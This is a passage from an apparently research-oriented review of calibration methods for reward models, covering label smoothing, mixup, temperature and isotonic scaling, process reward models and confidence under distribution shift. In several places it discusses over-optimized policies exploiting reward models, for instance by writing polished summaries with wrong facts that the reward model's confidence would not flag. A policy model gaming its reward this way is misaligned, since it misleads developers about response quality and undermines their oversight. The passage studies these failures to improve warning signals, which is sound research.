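Deep networks are not linear, and mixup did better than this in experiments with images. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on photos from ten categories and used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well its confidence separated such photos from unfamiliar images. Mixup raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.833 for photos from categories outside the training data, and from 0.733 to 0.959 for random noise.

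They also moved photos away from the training data in random directions, by increasing amounts. The ordinary network's confidence first fell and then rose again as the images degenerated into noise, which would make any alarm based on low confidence unreliable. With mixup, confidence and accuracy both declined gradually. Ideally, a reward model's confidence would behave this way as the policy drifts.

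However, a policy drifts toward higher reward rather than in a random direction, and as the reward rises, so does the reward model's confidence that the response beats a fixed reference. Optimization therefore selects the unfamiliar responses on which confidence has failed to drop. An over-optimized policy also tends to write fluent text with unusual content or style. Such text is more like a photo from a new category than like noise, and the improvement was small for photos from new categories.

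### How much softening is enough?

On familiar data, the benefit depends on the amount of softening. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained the same network four ways on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photos with 10 and 100 categories.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
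| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

Mild mixup lowered the ECE. Strong mixup and label smoothing improved accuracy but raised the ECE, at least for this network. Label smoothing did improve calibration in most of the team's other experiments. They attribute the high ECE of strong mixup to underconfidence. When they blended the images but kept the hard label of the image with the larger share, the calibration benefit disappeared, so the soft labels were essential to it.

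Softening the labels can also lower confidence too much when another method has already lowered it. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, trained ensembles of four image classifiers and averaged their predictions. Averaging reduces confidence wherever the members disagree, and these ensembles were already well calibrated. Mixup again improved accuracy, but it made the ensembles underconfident, raising their ECE from 0.008 to 0.062 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.021 to 0.094 on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, especially with ε of 0.2 or more.

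The effect reversed when Wen and colleagues tested the same ensembles on corrupted photos. The ensembles without mixup were overconfident, and mixup lowered the ECE from 0.098 to 0.080 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.138 to 0.089 on CIFAR-100. No single amount of softening suited both kinds of photo. A developer who chooses ε by measuring the ECE on ordinary preference pairs could face the same problem, because the best value for those pairs may be far too small for an optimized policy's responses.

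Wen and colleagues argue that mixup harms ensembles because it conflates ambiguity in the data with epistemic uncertainty. Most photos in these datasets have one clear label, so the uncertainty that soft labels added was spurious. Some softening may be more appropriate for preference data, where annotators disagree, but soft labels still don't measure epistemic uncertainty.

The same paper also proposes checking after each pass through the data which categories the ensemble is overconfident about, and applying mixup only to those. With an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, this reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.064 to 0.012. For a reward model, a developer could group pairs by type of prompt instead, but the correction would still cover only the kinds of response the developer has labels for.

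### Better calibration, worse error detection

An alarm has to distinguish the responses that the reward model scores wrongly from those it scores correctly, an ability called discrimination. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods that improve calibration also help detect errors. They trained image classifiers in several ways and measured how well low confidence identified wrong predictions. In this test, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

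For a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC further, to 0.819. Three other types of network showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 6 to 9 points and mixup by 2 to 4. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC of ResNet110 fell from 0.850 to 0.840 with mixup and to about 0.83 with label smoothing.

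Mixup didn't make every measure worse. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, ResNet110 also accepts 45% of wrong ones if trained with hard labels, compared with 41% if trained with mixup. The right measure for an alarm depends on how many false alarms a developer can tolerate.

Zhu and colleagues found that the softer labels mainly lowered the confidence of correct predictions, which made it overlap more with the confidence of wrong ones. They argue that penalizing high confidence on every example erases information about how hard each one is. With hard labels, margins can keep growing on easy examples after they stall on difficult ones, whereas with label smoothing the margins on both approach the same limit.

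A short calculation for preference pairs supports the same conclusion. Let p be the true probability that people prefer the response that the reward model favors. Smoothing adds ε(2p − 1) to the slope of the expected loss. With ε = 0.1, this is +0.08 if the reward model is right and p is 90%, which pulls the margin down. If the reward model is wrong and p is 20%, it is −0.06, which pushes the margin up. Smoothing thus lowers confidence in correct predictions and hinders the correction of wrong ones. It would not change the order of the probabilities at the optimum, but a network trained on limited data does not reach the optimum on every new pair.

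Training can improve both calibration and error detection. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with a method that looks for flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC to 0.938 and cut the ECE to 0.005, and both results were better than those from hard labels or mixup.

### Results with reward models

Wang and colleagues studied label smoothing on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They first trained ten reward models on the same data and averaged their margins for each pair, counting a margin as positive if the model agreed with the human label. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. GPT-4's choices on held-out pairs supported this, agreeing with the human label on 96%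 of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of pairs with averages near zero, and only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages.

They then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data to see where smoothing helps.

- On the tenth of pairs with the largest average margins, hard labels let the training loss fall quickly to zero as the reward model learned superficial patterns. Smoothing prevented this, since with ε = 0.1, for example, the loss can't go below 0.33. Accuracy on held-out pairs improved markedly.
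- On a slice of ambiguous pairs, smoothing had almost no effect. The formula for the optimum would suggest as much, because it hardly moves probabilities that are already near 50%.
- On the tenth with the lowest averages, where most labels were probably wrong, smoothing reduced the damage. Reversing the labels also worked.

Next, they trained policies against five reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They left out the KL penalty so that differences between the reward models would show. With the ordinary reward model, the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply late in training and fluctuated strongly. It rose steadily with the three reward models that corrected for suspect labels, one of which used smoothing. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model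 on harmful prompts, and somewhat better on ordinary requests.

These runs are weak evidence for smoothing itself. Smoothing was applied only to the pairs with negative averages, and the reward model's loss had an extra term that widens the margins on strong preferences, which counteracts the limit smoothing puts on them. The two reward models with reversed labels gave similarly stable runs without smoothing. Reversing the lowest tenth of the labels also made a reward model's probabilities move to 0 and 1 in about half as many steps. A steadier run can therefore come from cleaner labels, even if the reward model is no less confident. A steady KL divergence also doesn't show that the responses keep improving.

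Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *GRAM*. They trained generative reward models with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1, changing nothing else. In a generative reward model, a language model reads the prompt and both responses and predicts the letter "A" or "B" for the better one. The probability of that letter measures how strongly the model prefers that response. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly on held-out data from the training source and on two outside benchmarks.

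| Test set | 3 billion parameters, hard labels | 3 billion, smoothed | 8 billion, hard labels | 8 billion, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training source | 65.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| RewardBench | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| HHH-Alignment | 77.2% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 79.5% |

Smoothing helped in five of the six comparisons, by about a point at most. The full GRAM method adds an earlier training stage in which the model learns, without preference labels, to write pairs of responses. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.6% on the held-out data and 83.6% on RewardBench. The GRAM paper calls smoothing critical to the method, but the extra stage also contributed to these scores.

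They also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with a fixed set from another model. The policy trained with the plain generative reward model won 6.8% of the comparisons, and smoothing raised this to 8.8%. Freezing the reward model's embeddings during training, without smoothing, gave 8.0%. The full method gave 12.6%. Each win rate comes from only the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, so these results can't show whether smoothing delayed the decline in quality.

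The team did track a gold reward in separate tests, using a reward model trained on other preference data. In best-of-n, the baseline reward models' gold scores declined once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to n of about 54. In PPO, the gold scores began to fall early while the proxy scores rose. The full GRAM model largely avoided both declines. This suggests its rewards were harder to exploit, but the method combines smoothing with the additional training stage, and these tests don't show which of the two was responsible.

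These accuracy gains don't show that calibration improved, since multiplying every margin by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but turn a 60% forecast into 98%. In the CIFAR experiments, strong mixup and label smoothing improved accuracy but worsened ECE. The image studies did measure calibration, but on fixed sets of photos that no policy had optimized. Testing whether softer labels give a better warning would require training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with hard labels and one with smoothing or mixup, optimizing a policy against each, and collecting fresh human labels at several points in both runs.

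## Can a reward model be calibrated after training?

A developer can also correct a trained reward model's probabilities without changing the model, which is called post-hoc calibration. The developer collects labeled pairs that the model has not seen and fits a simple formula that turns its margins into probabilities matching those labels. The pairs have to be new because training widens the margins on the pairs it uses, so a formula fitted to those would correct little of the model's overconfidence. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the simplest post-hoc method often works better than label smoothing.

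### Temperature, Platt and isotonic calibration

Temperature scaling divides every margin m by the same positive number T, so that the stated probability becomes

q = σ(m/T).

A T above 1 moves all probabilities toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The developer picks the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out pairs.

For the 100 invented preference pairs, the best T is about 2.2.

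| Margin | Original probability | Probability after dividing by 2.2 | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 79% | 75% |

The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.224. But a single number can't correct all three bins. The probabilities are now too low in the first two and still too high in the third, which has the large margins that optimization selects for.

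Platt scaling adds a shift b, giving q = σ(a·m + b). If the two responses come in random order, b should be zero, because swapping them reverses the sign of m and the two probabilities add up to 1 only if b = 0. The shift is useful when one side is always the policy's response and the other is a fixed reference. If the reward model overrates everything the policy writes by a similar amount, a negative b corrects for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also describes fitting σ(a·r + b) to the rewards of single responses. This requires people to judge whether each response is good in absolute terms, and such labels are harder to collect than comparisons.

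Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the pairs by margin and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed frequency goes down. In the example the frequencies already rise, so it would leave them at 58%, 70% and 75%. If annotators had agreed on only 13 of the 20 pairs in the top bin (65%), it would merge the top two bins and assign both 68% (34/50).

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores but overfits more easily. The top bin has only 20 pairs, so its 75% estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and much of the correction could be noise.

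In an overoptimized system, quality falls at the highest rewards. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can represent this fall, because temperature scaling keeps raising the probability as the margin grows, and isotonic regression replaces the fall with a flat step.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling never changes which response best-of-n selects, and neither does any other strictly increasing function of a single score, such as the rescaling that Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied to their proxies. The curve of gold reward against n therefore stays the same, including its peak.

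Isotonic regression is a partial exception because its steps create ties. In the earlier example, the reward model gives 0.99 to a faulty 0.1% of responses whose true quality is 0.2. With unlimited labels, isotonic regression would merge these with the good responses just below them, giving roughly the top 4% of responses the same score. If the system breaks ties at random, it selects a faulty response only about one time in 40 at large n, and average true quality levels off at about 0.87 instead of falling to 0.20. But the labels must include enough of the faulty responses, which even a large random sample can miss. If the system breaks ties by the original reward, it selects the faulty responses again.

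In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, dividing the rewards by T changes the objective to

E[r/T] − λ · KL = (1/T) · (E[r] − λT · KL).

The factor 1/T in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so temperature scaling is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient λ by T. With T = 2.2, a coefficient of 0.05 has the effect of 0.11. In the gold-reward experiments, a stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Temperature scaling would have had only that effect too, and a developer could get it without calibration labels by increasing λ.

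In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, even this effect disappears. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one, which determines whether training makes that response more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dividing all rewards by T therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, as does adding a constant to all rewards. GRPO usually applies its KL penalty separately from the rewards, so the strength of the penalty doesn't change either. The scale of the rewards still matters in variants that skip the division by the standard deviation.

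### When calibration does change training

The result differs if the developer trains the policy on the calibrated probability itself, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Suppose a group has three responses whose rewards exceed that of a reference response by 1, 2 and 6.

| Training signal | Advantage of response 1 | Advantage of response 2 | Advantage of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 |
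| Reward divided by 2.2 | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 |
| Sigmoid of the reward | −1.27 | 0.10 | 1.17 |

Training on raw rewards makes the middle response less likely, while training on probabilities makes it slightly more likely, because 88% is closer to 99.8% than to 73%.

The best policy can change too. A policy that always beats the reference by a margin of 2 has a lower average reward than one that alternates between margins of 0 and 5, but it has a higher average probability of winning (88% versus 75%). Training on probabilities therefore favors reliable improvements over occasional very high rewards. This may reduce overoptimization, and the sigmoid-like reward shaping described earlier did raise win rates. But the benefit comes from flattening high rewards, which doesn't require accurate probabilities.

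### A threshold, but no sign of unfamiliar responses

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that raw Bradley-Terry rewards make it hard to set a trusted threshold for accepting a response. Post-hoc calibration makes this easier. For example, a developer could send a pair to human reviewers whenever the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response is below 70%. On pairs like the held-out ones used for calibration, a prediction of 70% would mean that people prefer that response about 70% of the time.

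However, the developer can write the same rule without calibration. With T = 2.2, a probability below 70% corresponds to a margin below 1.9, so both versions flag the same pairs. Calibration lets the developer estimate the error rate at a given margin, but it doesn't make the margin better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

The temperature scaling formula's only input is the margin. If a familiar response and a very unusual one both beat the reference by 4, both get a probability of 86% instead of the original 98%. If the policy then learns to produce margins of 8.8, the calibrated probability returns to 98%, so temperature scaling only delays the point at which confidence saturates.

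Refitting the formula on fresh labels does provide new information. Suppose a developer refits Platt scaling at several checkpoints, using labeled comparisons between the current policy and a reference. If the slope a shrinks toward zero, larger margins no longer predict human preferences as well. A negative slope means responses with higher rewards tend to be worse. Temperature scaling would hide this reversal because T must be positive. The best fit would be an ever larger T, with all probabilities close to 50%.

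*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends refitting the calibration formula with 50 to 200 labeled examples when the data change, and estimates that this usually closes 80–90% of the calibration gap. This estimate depends on the model still ranking the new examples well, which overoptimization puts in doubt. The guide also warns that a formula fitted at an earlier checkpoint becomes invalid as the policy changes.

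### One formula for many kinds of prompt

A single formula can also fail before the policy has changed. Suppose half of the pairs are about code and half about fiction, and in each pair the reward model gives the response it scores higher an 80% chance of being preferred. Annotators agree with the reward model 90% of the time on code and 70% of the time on fiction. The average is 80%, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated and the best single temperature is 1, but the right temperatures are 0.63 for code and 1.64 for fiction. If the share of fiction rises to 80%, average agreement drops to 74%, although neither the reward model nor the quality of the responses has changed. A monitor of overall calibration could then raise a false alarm.

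Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such opposing errors in 12 language models on four datasets. They trained a small network to place examples with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors within each neighborhood. On one dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, the models predicted which response people preferred. Qwen3-8B's overall calibration there looked only moderately poor, but the method found large groups of pairs on which the model was strongly overconfident and others on which it was strongly underconfident. Splitting the data into its original "helpful" and "harmless" parts did not reveal these groups.

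In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error of the worse-calibrated group exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These groups contained 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the overall error but worked less consistently within the groups, and often worsened the calibration of examples that were already well calibrated. The models were prompted base models rather than trained reward models, so the size of the problem may differ for reward models.

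Correcting each group separately is not always worth the extra effort. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that Platt and temperature scaling can perform comparably to more elaborate methods for calibrating many groups at once. Using separate temperatures for code and fiction also leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged, because all the candidates answer the same prompt and are therefore scaled by the same temperature.

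### Calibrating process reward models

The most detailed comparison of these methods on reward models covers process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished response. Developers often read the score as the probability that the policy will reach the correct answer if it continues from that step. They can check this probability with an answer key, so they don't need human judges for the labels.

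Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this reading with six policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote eight solutions to each of 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. It then wrote eight continuations from every intermediate step, and the share that were correct served as that step's label. The main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was overconfident, especially about weak policies and hard problems. This is partly because its input doesn't identify the policy that will continue the solution, and a strong policy may easily finish a partial solution that a weak one has little chance of completing.

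As an alternative to post-hoc formulas, the team fine-tuned a small set of added weights and a new output layer for each policy. The new layer predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. Unlike temperature scaling, which adjusts only the original score, this method can also use the question and the reasoning so far. The table compares the ECE of the original scores with that of the new median predictions. The calibration questions resemble MATH500 but not the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition.

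| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, where nearly all scores were too high. They generally failed on AIME, where a score that was reasonable for a MATH question was far too high.

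The low calibration errors on AIME partly reflect how hard the problems are. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of them per attempt, so a forecast of zero for every step would also have a very low ECE. When every bin counts equally, the average calibration gap for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME is still 0.40 after fine-tuning, down from 0.46. By the same measure, two of the six policies had slightly worse calibration on MATH500 after fine-tuning.

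Park and colleagues used the calibrated probabilities to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 99%, this gives 7 attempts at p = 50% and 90 attempts at p = 5%. The team used the predicted 10% quantile as a cautious value for p and capped N at 64. With the original scores, the formula gave only about one attempt per question, so accuracy was no better than without selection. With the calibrated scores, Llama-3.2-1B reached 46.2% on MATH500 using 64% of the full budget, versus 47.6% for best-of-64 and 22.6% for a single attempt. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 83.7% with 23% of the budget, versus 85.4% for best-of-64. On AIME, the method saved less than 10% of the budget for every policy.

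In these best-of-n tests, the calibrated scores determined only the number of attempts, and the original reward model still chose the final answer. Another process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, had scores that were fairly well calibrated on average from the start, but it was poor at choosing between finished solutions, so selection made the answers worse. With R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, a single attempt was correct 67.3% of the time and best-of-64 only 53.0%. Using calibrated scores to set the number of attempts raised best-of-n accuracy to 61.4%, still below that of a single attempt.

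Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error. The reward model may misjudge the policy that produced its training labels, and the current policy may succeed more or less often than that policy. Their method combines several reward heads, gives more weight to those predicted to be reliable for the current step, and then shifts weight toward lower scores. On four benchmarks of questions about images, it reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. The second source of error arises only with unfinished solutions, whose chance of success depends on which policy completes them. Ordinary reward models don't have it because they score finished responses.

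### Correcting known biases

Other post-hoc methods use a property of the response besides its score, so they can change which response ranks higher. They are "calibration" only in the sense that they remove a bias.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. The method estimates the bonus from the average reward of responses of similar length and subtracts it. It needs no labels and takes 30 seconds for 300,000 responses. It raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, with changes from −1.0 to +9.2 for individual models. The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality in the data, so where longer answers really are better, it also subtracts part of the reward for quality.

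In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) correct reward models that overrate a particular language model's responses. They use human votes on the website Chatbot Arena to estimate how often that model beats another one. They then shift the rewards for its responses by a constant so that the reward model's average predicted probability of a win matches this rate. Finally, they relabel pairs of responses using the adjusted rewards and train the reward model further on these pairs, so the method is not purely post-hoc. Across five reward models, this raised scores on the benchmark RM-Bench by 0.74 points on average, though the one that had overrated the language model least did not improve.

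CHARM corrects the gap between predicted and actual win rates, which is the same on-policy calibration error that could serve as a warning. The overrated models had all gone through preference optimization, as a policy in training does. But Chatbot Arena has votes only on models that people have already used, so it has none on a policy in the middle of training. Length correction is also limited because the developer has to name the bias in advance. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may gain it through another bias that the correction doesn't cover, such as a preference for a confident tone.

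## What happens to calibration on unfamiliar responses?

A post-hoc correction calibrates a reward model on one set of labeled pairs. Once a policy generates responses unlike the ones in those pairs, the reward model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Researchers first tested this on classifiers, whose inputs they could make less familiar in controlled steps.

### Classifiers under increasing shift

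In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photos with 1,000 categories. They tested the classifiers on photos distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. They compared an unmodified network with three alternatives: temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows the ECE across the distorted versions of each dataset.

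| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median calibration error on CIFAR-10, but its ECE was still 0.18 or more on a quarter of the distorted versions. Its ECE was lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile but much higher at the upper quartile. A developer who tested only on photos similar to the training data could therefore have picked the wrong method.

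The team also trained a network to predict whether people would click on an online advertisement, which is a yes-or-no outcome like a preference. To make the data less familiar, they replaced some input features with random values. Temperature scaling then raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, didn't lower it either. A temperature below 1 would explain the increase from temperature scaling, because it corrects slight underconfidence on familiar data but adds to the network's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

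Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a similar test on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with 110 million parameters each. For each of three tasks, they trained the models on one dataset and tested them on another. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a passage is most plausible. They fitted the temperature on the familiar dataset only, and trained a second version of each model with label smoothing at 0.1. The table gives the ECE for RoBERTa.

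| Task and labels | Familiar data | Familiar, with temperature | Unfamiliar data | Unfamiliar, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, hard labels | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Inference, smoothed | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Paraphrase, hard labels | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Paraphrase, smoothed | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| Continuation, hard labels | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
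| Continuation, smoothed | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

The shift was largest on the continuation task, where accuracy with hard labels fell from 82% to 42%. Temperature scaling made the model almost perfectly calibrated on the familiar data but barely helped on the unfamiliar data. The best temperature was 1.10 for the familiar data and 2.77 for the unfamiliar data, so a developer with labels only for the familiar data could not have found the second value.

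Label smoothing gave the worst calibration on familiar data but, on the continuation task, by far the best on unfamiliar data. Smoothing lowers confidence on both kinds of data, so it improves calibration when accuracy happens to drop by a similar amount. On the inference task, where the shift was milder, smoothing made calibration worse on unfamiliar data too. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) found the same pattern. Smoothing raised the ECE on every familiar dataset and lowered it on every unfamiliar one, except with RoBERTa on the inference task.

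### Do newer models behave differently?

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested post-hoc calibration on newer vision models. The correction worked well on ordinary photos and at the two mildest levels of distortion, but its benefit shrank sharply as the distortion grew. Under severe distortion, it made the calibration of some models worse.

Recent studies of language models mostly concern a model's confidence in its own answers, but the difficulty is the same. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on math problems in some languages and tested them in others. Its main method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities. A variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the main method under every kind of shift, and worse than the raw probabilities when the shift was to a different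 set of math problems.

Other training methods reduce the loss of calibration. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on math, then tested them on science and trivia questions. Its method had the lowest ECE on both, but some other methods had slightly better discrimination, which matters more than ECE for an alarm.

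### A reward model on translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured an ordinary reward model's calibration under distribution shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a public model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with less than half a billion parameters. The test data were human comparisons of summaries, a kind of data the reward model had trained on. Each prompt was a text to summarize, and the two responses were summaries of it.

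The team machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish and kept the original human labels. The table averages the three languages. Its last column is the highest average confidence possible given the other two numbers, since average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
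|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 | 84.2% |

The reward model was already poorly calibrated in English. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and made calibration worse, with very similar results in all three languages. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and slightly improved calibration.

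If the reward model was overconfident at every level, the last column gives its actual average confidence. In that case, translated summaries would have lowered its confidence by only about 1 point, and translated prompts by almost 6. An alarm based on average confidence would have responded to the translated prompts, which did little harm, but only weakly to the translated summaries.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the translation itself. If annotators preferred a summary for its smooth phrasing, a clumsy translation can remove that advantage and make the original label wrong. This would make the reward model look more overconfident than it was.

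### Overconfident first, calibrated later

Translation gives only one degree of unfamiliarity, so the team also added noise in steps. With some probability, they deleted a word, replaced it with a random word, or inserted one. They repeated this with ten sets of random changes.

With a little noise in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. With a lot of noise, confidence dropped quickly and caught up with accuracy, leaving the reward model better calibrated than on clean summaries. Results on translated text were similar to those on text where each word had about a 15% chance of being changed, which is in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues suggest that foreign text was not very unfamiliar to the reward model because its underlying language model had already learned several languages.

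The good calibration at the far end is not very useful. When two summaries consist mostly of random words, neither is better, and accuracy against the original labels approaches 50%. A reward model that assigns probabilities near 50% to every such pair is then well calibrated, but as uninformative as a constant forecast.

Because accuracy falls before confidence does, an alarm triggered by low confidence would miss the early drop in accuracy and go off only once the responses had become very unfamiliar. The measured calibration error (ECE) rises early but later falls again. Suppose a reward model is 85% confident and 75% accurate on familiar responses, 83% confident and 65% accurate on slightly unfamiliar ones, and 65% confident and 55% accurate on more unfamiliar ones. The gap goes from 10 points to 18 and back to 10, although accuracy has fallen by 20 points. A developer who sees the ECE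 return to its old level should therefore check accuracy before concluding that the problem has gone away.

Noise in the prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the team expected, even when the prompts were completely random. The reward model apparently judged summaries largely by how they read, without comparing them closely with the source text. A policy could exploit this by writing polished summaries that get the facts wrong, and the reward model's confidence would not reveal the errors.

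### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs without labels. They adapted the energy score, a method from image classification, to the rewards of two responses A and B:

S = −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

A high S marks the pair as unfamiliar. In a classifier, the raw output for a category should grow as the input looks more like that category's training examples. If all the outputs are low, the input probably resembles nothing in the training data.

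The score worked moderately well on the translations, with an AUROC of 0.728 for translated summaries, 0.631 for translated prompts and 0.771 when both were translated. But with translated summaries, a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly misclassified about 71% of the other kind. Detection improved with more noise, and the energy score beat plain confidence in that test.

Some algebra shows what the score measures. With m for the margin between the two responses,

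S = −(r(A) + r(B))/2 − log(2 · cosh(m/2)).

The last term depends only on the size of the margin, so it contains the same information as the reward model's confidence. The rest of the energy score comes from the average reward of the two responses, so that average must explain the score's advantage over confidence. The average reward tended to be lower for noisy text.

This is a problem because S depends on the constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt. If the rewards of two responses are 1 and 0, S is −1.3. If the constant for another prompt is 5 higher, responses of the same quality get rewards of 6 and 5, and S is −6.3. The second pair looks far more familiar, although the margins are equal. Training also doesn't push both rewards up on familiar pairs, because the loss pushes the preferred response's reward up and the other one down with equal force.

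In the test with translated summaries, every English prompt appeared in both groups, so the constants added noise to the comparison but did not bias it. If the prompts differ between the groups, the constants can also bias the result. A developer could cancel them by subtracting the reward of a fixed reference response to the same prompt. But the score would then mostly reflect how far the policy's rewards exceed the reference's, which is the proxy reward with its sign reversed.

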